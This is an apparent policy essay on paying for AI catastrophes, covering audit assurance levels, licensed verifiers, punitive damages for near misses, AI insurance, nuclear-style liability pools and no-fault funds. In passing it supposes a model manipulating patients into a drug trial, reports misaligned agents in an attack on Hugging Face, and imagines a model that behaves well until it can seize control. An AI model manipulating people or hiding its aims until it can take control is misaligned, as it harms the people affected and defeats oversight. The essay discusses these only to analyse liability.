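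In January 2026 a group led by Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, proposed four levels of assurance for frontier AI audits. The lowest is a short audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. These levels would help readers interpret a phrase like "independently assessed", which could now describe ten days with a model or eleven weeks inside a company. METR's reviews have so far depended too much on Anthropic's good faith to reach the highest level.

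The FRONTIER Act would go beyond voluntary levels by making the largest developers hire licensed outside verifiers. In 2019 Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had already proposed licensing private firms to regulate how AI companies achieve goals set by governments. Every developer would have to hire one of these firms, which could pay researchers more than a government department can and would have a commercial reason to invent cheaper and better tests.

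Licensed verifiers would have a commercial reason to please their customers. Gujarat's auditors had official approval too, and it did not keep them honest while the plants could choose among them. A licence protects the public only if the government can find out when to revoke it and is willing to do so. The government could require developers to pay into a common fund and then assign each one a verifier, perhaps by drawing lots among the three best qualified. A developer could still object to a verifier that worked for a rival, but would have to give a reason.

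An administration could also abuse this power by assigning hostile verifiers to its critics and lenient ones to its friends. Assigning verifiers by lot and publishing the reasons for every licence decision would make that harder.

Someone also has to write the standards that verifiers apply. Without standards, the government would find it hard to refuse a licence to a bad verifier, as it would under Anthropic's leaked draft bill. A regulator could begin with claims that take little new science to check, for example that filters cover every conversation they are supposed to, or that a developer keeps complete logs of its agents' internet access. It could add standards for misalignment once researchers agree on how to measure it.

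## Who could pay for a catastrophe

Even strict auditors will miss some dangers, and there may be nobody who can pay for the largest harms that follow. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate," might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic first published the warning on October 26 and repeated it in the amended prospectus of November 10, which Irreplaceable Education Fund cites.

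Companies list even remote dangers in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The point about capacity is easier to believe, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $750 billion of capital in 2025, and that capital also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

### The judgment-proof problem

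A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. PG&E, California's largest electricity company, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 because it faced about $30 billion in claims over wildfires linked to its equipment. The trust that compensated the victims could pay only about 70% of the value of their approved claims.

The problem also weakens a company's incentive to prevent harm. If a company's model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm, the expected cost to society would be $100 million a year. If the company could pay at most $50 billion, its own expected loss would be only $5 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $20 million a year would leave society $80 million a year better off but the company $15 million a year worse off.

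The company may also work on the wrong risk, because it loses the same $50 billion whether it does $50 billion of harm or $1 trillion. A 2 in 10,000 chance each year of a $50 billion accident would cost it an average of $10 million a year, compared with $5 million for a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion accident. It would therefore fix the first risk before the second, although the second is ten times worse for society.

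The leading developers are richer than this imaginary company. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and its share sale has since added tens of billions. But a company in the example with $131 billion at stake would still expect to lose only about $13 million a year. It would need to have $200 billion at stake before the precaution paid for itself. Victims might not get all of Anthropic's money, because its suppliers would also have claims. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's shares are worth far more than its cash, but their price would probably collapse just when victims needed to be paid.

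### Charging for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes to recover the missing $95 million through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. If an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, its developer would pay for both the harm and the larger risk. Weil imagines a model that runs a drug trial and manipulates patients into joining when too few volunteer. The patients could sue over their injuries, but a more capable model with the same flaw might do far more damage.

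Suppose a warning incident with the same cause as the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. Punitive damages of $9.5 billion per incident would cost the company $95 million a year on average, which brings its expected losses up to the full $100 million. Because the company can afford to pay $9.5 billion, it would now buy the $20 million precaution.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets out Weil's formula for the punitive damages that one victim would receive:

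*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for ($95 million here). *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total expected loss that the developer could pay for. If a warning incident does $100 million of damage to a single victim, *C*ₚ is $100 million and *C*ₜ is 1% of that, or $1 million. The victim then receives $95 million × 100, or $9.5 billion, if the last term equals one.

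That last term measures how closely the small harm is linked to the large one. If precautions that halve the victim's risk also halve the catastrophic risk, *E*ₚ is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average for all the harms that courts can compensate. Weil included this term because a developer might otherwise suppress the warning incidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. He concedes this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

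Courts would find *N* very hard to estimate. If one expert puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the right award for the same incident is $9.5 billion by the first estimate and $95 million by the second. Weil wants juries to ask what a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or released the model. Juries could use tests of whether the model could follow particular routes to disaster and whether it would. But they would still need a probability, so a rating like Anthropic's "low" would not be enough.

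American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be lawful, and in this example they are 95 times the compensation. A legislature could probably avoid that limit by charging the developer $95 million a year for the risk, but officials would then have to make the same estimate without evidence from a real incident.

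The remedy also depends on how many warning incidents happen for each catastrophe. The table continues the example and leaves out ordinary compensation for the warning incidents.

| Warning incidents per catastrophe | Punitive damages needed for each | Most the company could pay | Its expected yearly cost | Does it buy the $20 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | $9.5 billion | $50 billion | $100 million | Yes |
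| **10** | $95 billion | $50 billion | $55 million | Yes |
| **1** | $950 billion | $50 billion | $10 million | No |
| **None** | – | – | $5 million | No |

Weil thinks ten warnings per catastrophe would probably be too few to make developers deal with the most extreme risks. Ten are enough here because the precaution is cheap. The company would still refuse a $60 million precaution, even though society should want it.

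The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that misaligned agents sometimes give warnings. A model that behaved well until it could seize control would give none, and courts would have nothing to punish. Weil accepts that if warnings turn out unlikely, governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do medicines.

### What insurers are doing

Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance, with requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him in February. Developers already find it hard to buy the insurance they want. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, one source thought the figure was much lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell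 far short of possible claims.

Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Semafor reported that some of this would come from its own funds. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company also disclosed that its directors' insurance was becoming more expensive and that it had given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover other people's losses without a fixed limit. According to EconoFact, some AI companies have considered insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money. That may help a company pay its bills on time, but victims could already claim that money.

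Businesses that use AI often have some insurance against its risks without knowing how much. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of the risk from AI agents falls under older cyber, professional and general liability policies. Insurers did not price these policies with agents in mind, and some are now excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

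Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Since 2018, the German company Munich Re has covered AI systems that perform worse than promised, and the start-up Armilla began selling liability cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Most of the new policies pay out millions or tens of millions of dollars at most. Insurers publish few prices. Trout and colleagues suggest basing prices on a system's test scores, its safeguards and the industry that uses it. They think policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers work together, though Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in that forecast. Even a $5 billion policy would cover only 0.5% of a $1 trillion loss.

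Insurers most fear many customers claiming at once. If 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and their losses are independent, the total will nearly always be between $80 million and $120 million, which an insurer can plan for. If all 10,000 use the same model and one fault would hit them all, the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers "don’t yet have enough capacity" for the companies that supply models.

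### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to demand safeguards. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and it still tests products. AI insurers could similarly inspect developers' logs, charge companies with good security less, or refuse to cover reckless ones.

But insurance also makes the companies that buy it less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers reduce harm only when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He expects them to be most useful for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, since neither a company's customers nor a company that could not pay the full damages has enough reason to prevent them.

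In the example, legally requiring the company to carry $50 billion of insurance would achieve little, because the insurer would also expect to lose only $5 million a year. With $250 billion of cover, the insurer would expect to lose $25 million a year without the precaution and nothing with it. It could then offer the company a discount of more than $20 million for buying the precaution.

No insurer can offer that much, so Trout wants the law to push the few leading developers into a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Five companies pledging $50 billion each would provide the full $250 billion. If a precaution at one company cost $20 million and saved the group $25 million, the other four would have good reason to insist on it. Trout would forbid a company to use an insurer that it alone owns, since the company would still be covering its losses with its own money.

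Cyber insurance has a discouraging record. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that the market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers learned to price the risk but not to get customers to reduce it. Trout also cites insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to hide information.

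Insurers may be making similar mistakes with AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, however, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. A mutual for developers would have more expertise, but its inspectors would need the same access that METR has had to negotiate. Its members might also agree to be lenient with one another. Even an honest mutual would reject a precaution that cost $30 million, because it would ignore any loss above $250 billion.

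### The nuclear industry's scheme

American nuclear companies already share liability in a similar way. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls the nuclear industry the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), reactor operators face strict liability under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and claims go through them, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault.

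The operator of each US nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country pay up to about $158 million per reactor, with no more than about $25 million per reactor due in any year. Trout and colleagues put the total from reactor owners at about $13 billion, but with about 95 reactors the current maximum is roughly $15 billion. Beyond that, the companies owe nothing more for the accident, and Congress has promised to decide how to compensate any remaining victims.

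Nuclear plant owners have a strong interest in one another's safety because each could have to pay for another's accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute that inspects and rates plants, and the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to the institute. Insurers paid about $71 million over that accident, and the second layer of coverage has never been used.

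A worse accident could easily exhaust both layers. Japanese law made the Tokyo Electric Power Company liable without limit for the Fukushima disaster of 2011, but required it to have only 120 billion yen of cover for the site. Compensation has since exceeded 10 trillion yen, or more than $60 billion. Despite the company's unlimited liability, the government had to finance most of the payments through a new public body. It took control of the company in 2012.

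An AI scheme would need much larger pledges from far fewer companies. People go on buying electricity after a nuclear accident, but an AI catastrophe could drive customers and investors away from every developer at once. Pledges to pay later would be worth least when victims needed them, so the companies should put much of the money aside in advance. A model's influence on a criminal's plans is harder to trace than radiation, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident.

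Weil objects to Price-Anderson's cap on liability. He thinks a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if the aim is to make developers careful. He adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can write equivalent rules for AI. He is right about low caps. If Anthropic could pay $131 billion and the law capped its liability at $15 billion, the company would lose most of its financial reason to prevent a disaster. A cap higher than the value of everything a company owns would change little, because bankruptcy already limits what the company can pay.

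### No-fault compensation funds

A no-fault fund pays victims whether or not anyone was careless. Since 1988 the American vaccine injury programme has paid out more than $5 billion, mostly from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Claimants generally have to apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer.

A similar fund for AI could help people whom the courts cannot, such as fraud victims who will never learn which model the thief used. It would suit frequent, moderate harms better than catastrophes. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, a 1% levy would raise about $670 million a year, and raising $1 trillion would take nearly 1,500 years. A flat levy would also give developers no reason to be careful, because a safe developer would pay the same rate as a reckless one.

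California dealt with that problem when it created a wildfire fund after PG&E's bankruptcy. Electricity companies and their customers agreed to put in $21 billion over time. A company that causes a fire may have to repay the fund, but the law caps the repayment if the company holds a valid safety certificate. To get one, it needs an approved plan for preventing fires, a safety committee on its board and executive pay tied to safety. Even so, one fire near Los Angeles in January 2025 threatened to use up the fund, and legislators added $18 billion that September.

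### Who bears the rest

Whatever developers, insurers and funds cannot pay falls on the victims or on taxpayers. Taxpayers should usually bear it, because a government can spread the cost over millions of people and several decades. Private investors also charge a lot to cover very rare disasters. If they set aside $1 billion against a 1 in 10,000 annual risk, they expect to lose $100,000 a year, but they will charge about $50 million a year if they want a return five percentage points above that of a safe investment. A government can instead borrow the money if the disaster happens.

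Governments also step in because panic can multiply the damage. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, most insurers stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction projects. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring insurers to offer terrorism cover and promising to share the largest losses. The government now pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, until the industry's insured losses reach $100 billion in a year.

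The American government charges nothing in advance for this promise. A free promise to AI developers would subsidize risk-taking. In the example, the mutual covers $250 billion of a $1 trillion loss and the state bears the other $750 billion, which costs taxpayers an average of $75 million a year per company. The state could charge each company $75 million and waive the fee for those that took the $20 million precaution. Every company would then take the precaution, provided officials could estimate the risk and check that the precaution worked.

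A state that bears the largest losses can reasonably ask developers for more than a fee. Like any insurer, it should be able to inspect what it covers, so it could require developers to admit auditors, keep complete logs and report incidents. It could also set a minimum sum that each developer must keep available for victims, and suspend a training run that no private insurer would insure at any price. These powers matter most for the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

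Congress had a strong bargaining position in 1957 because nuclear companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from ruinous claims. AI developers have gone ahead without such protection, so Congress has less to offer them and would probably have to impose its conditions by law.
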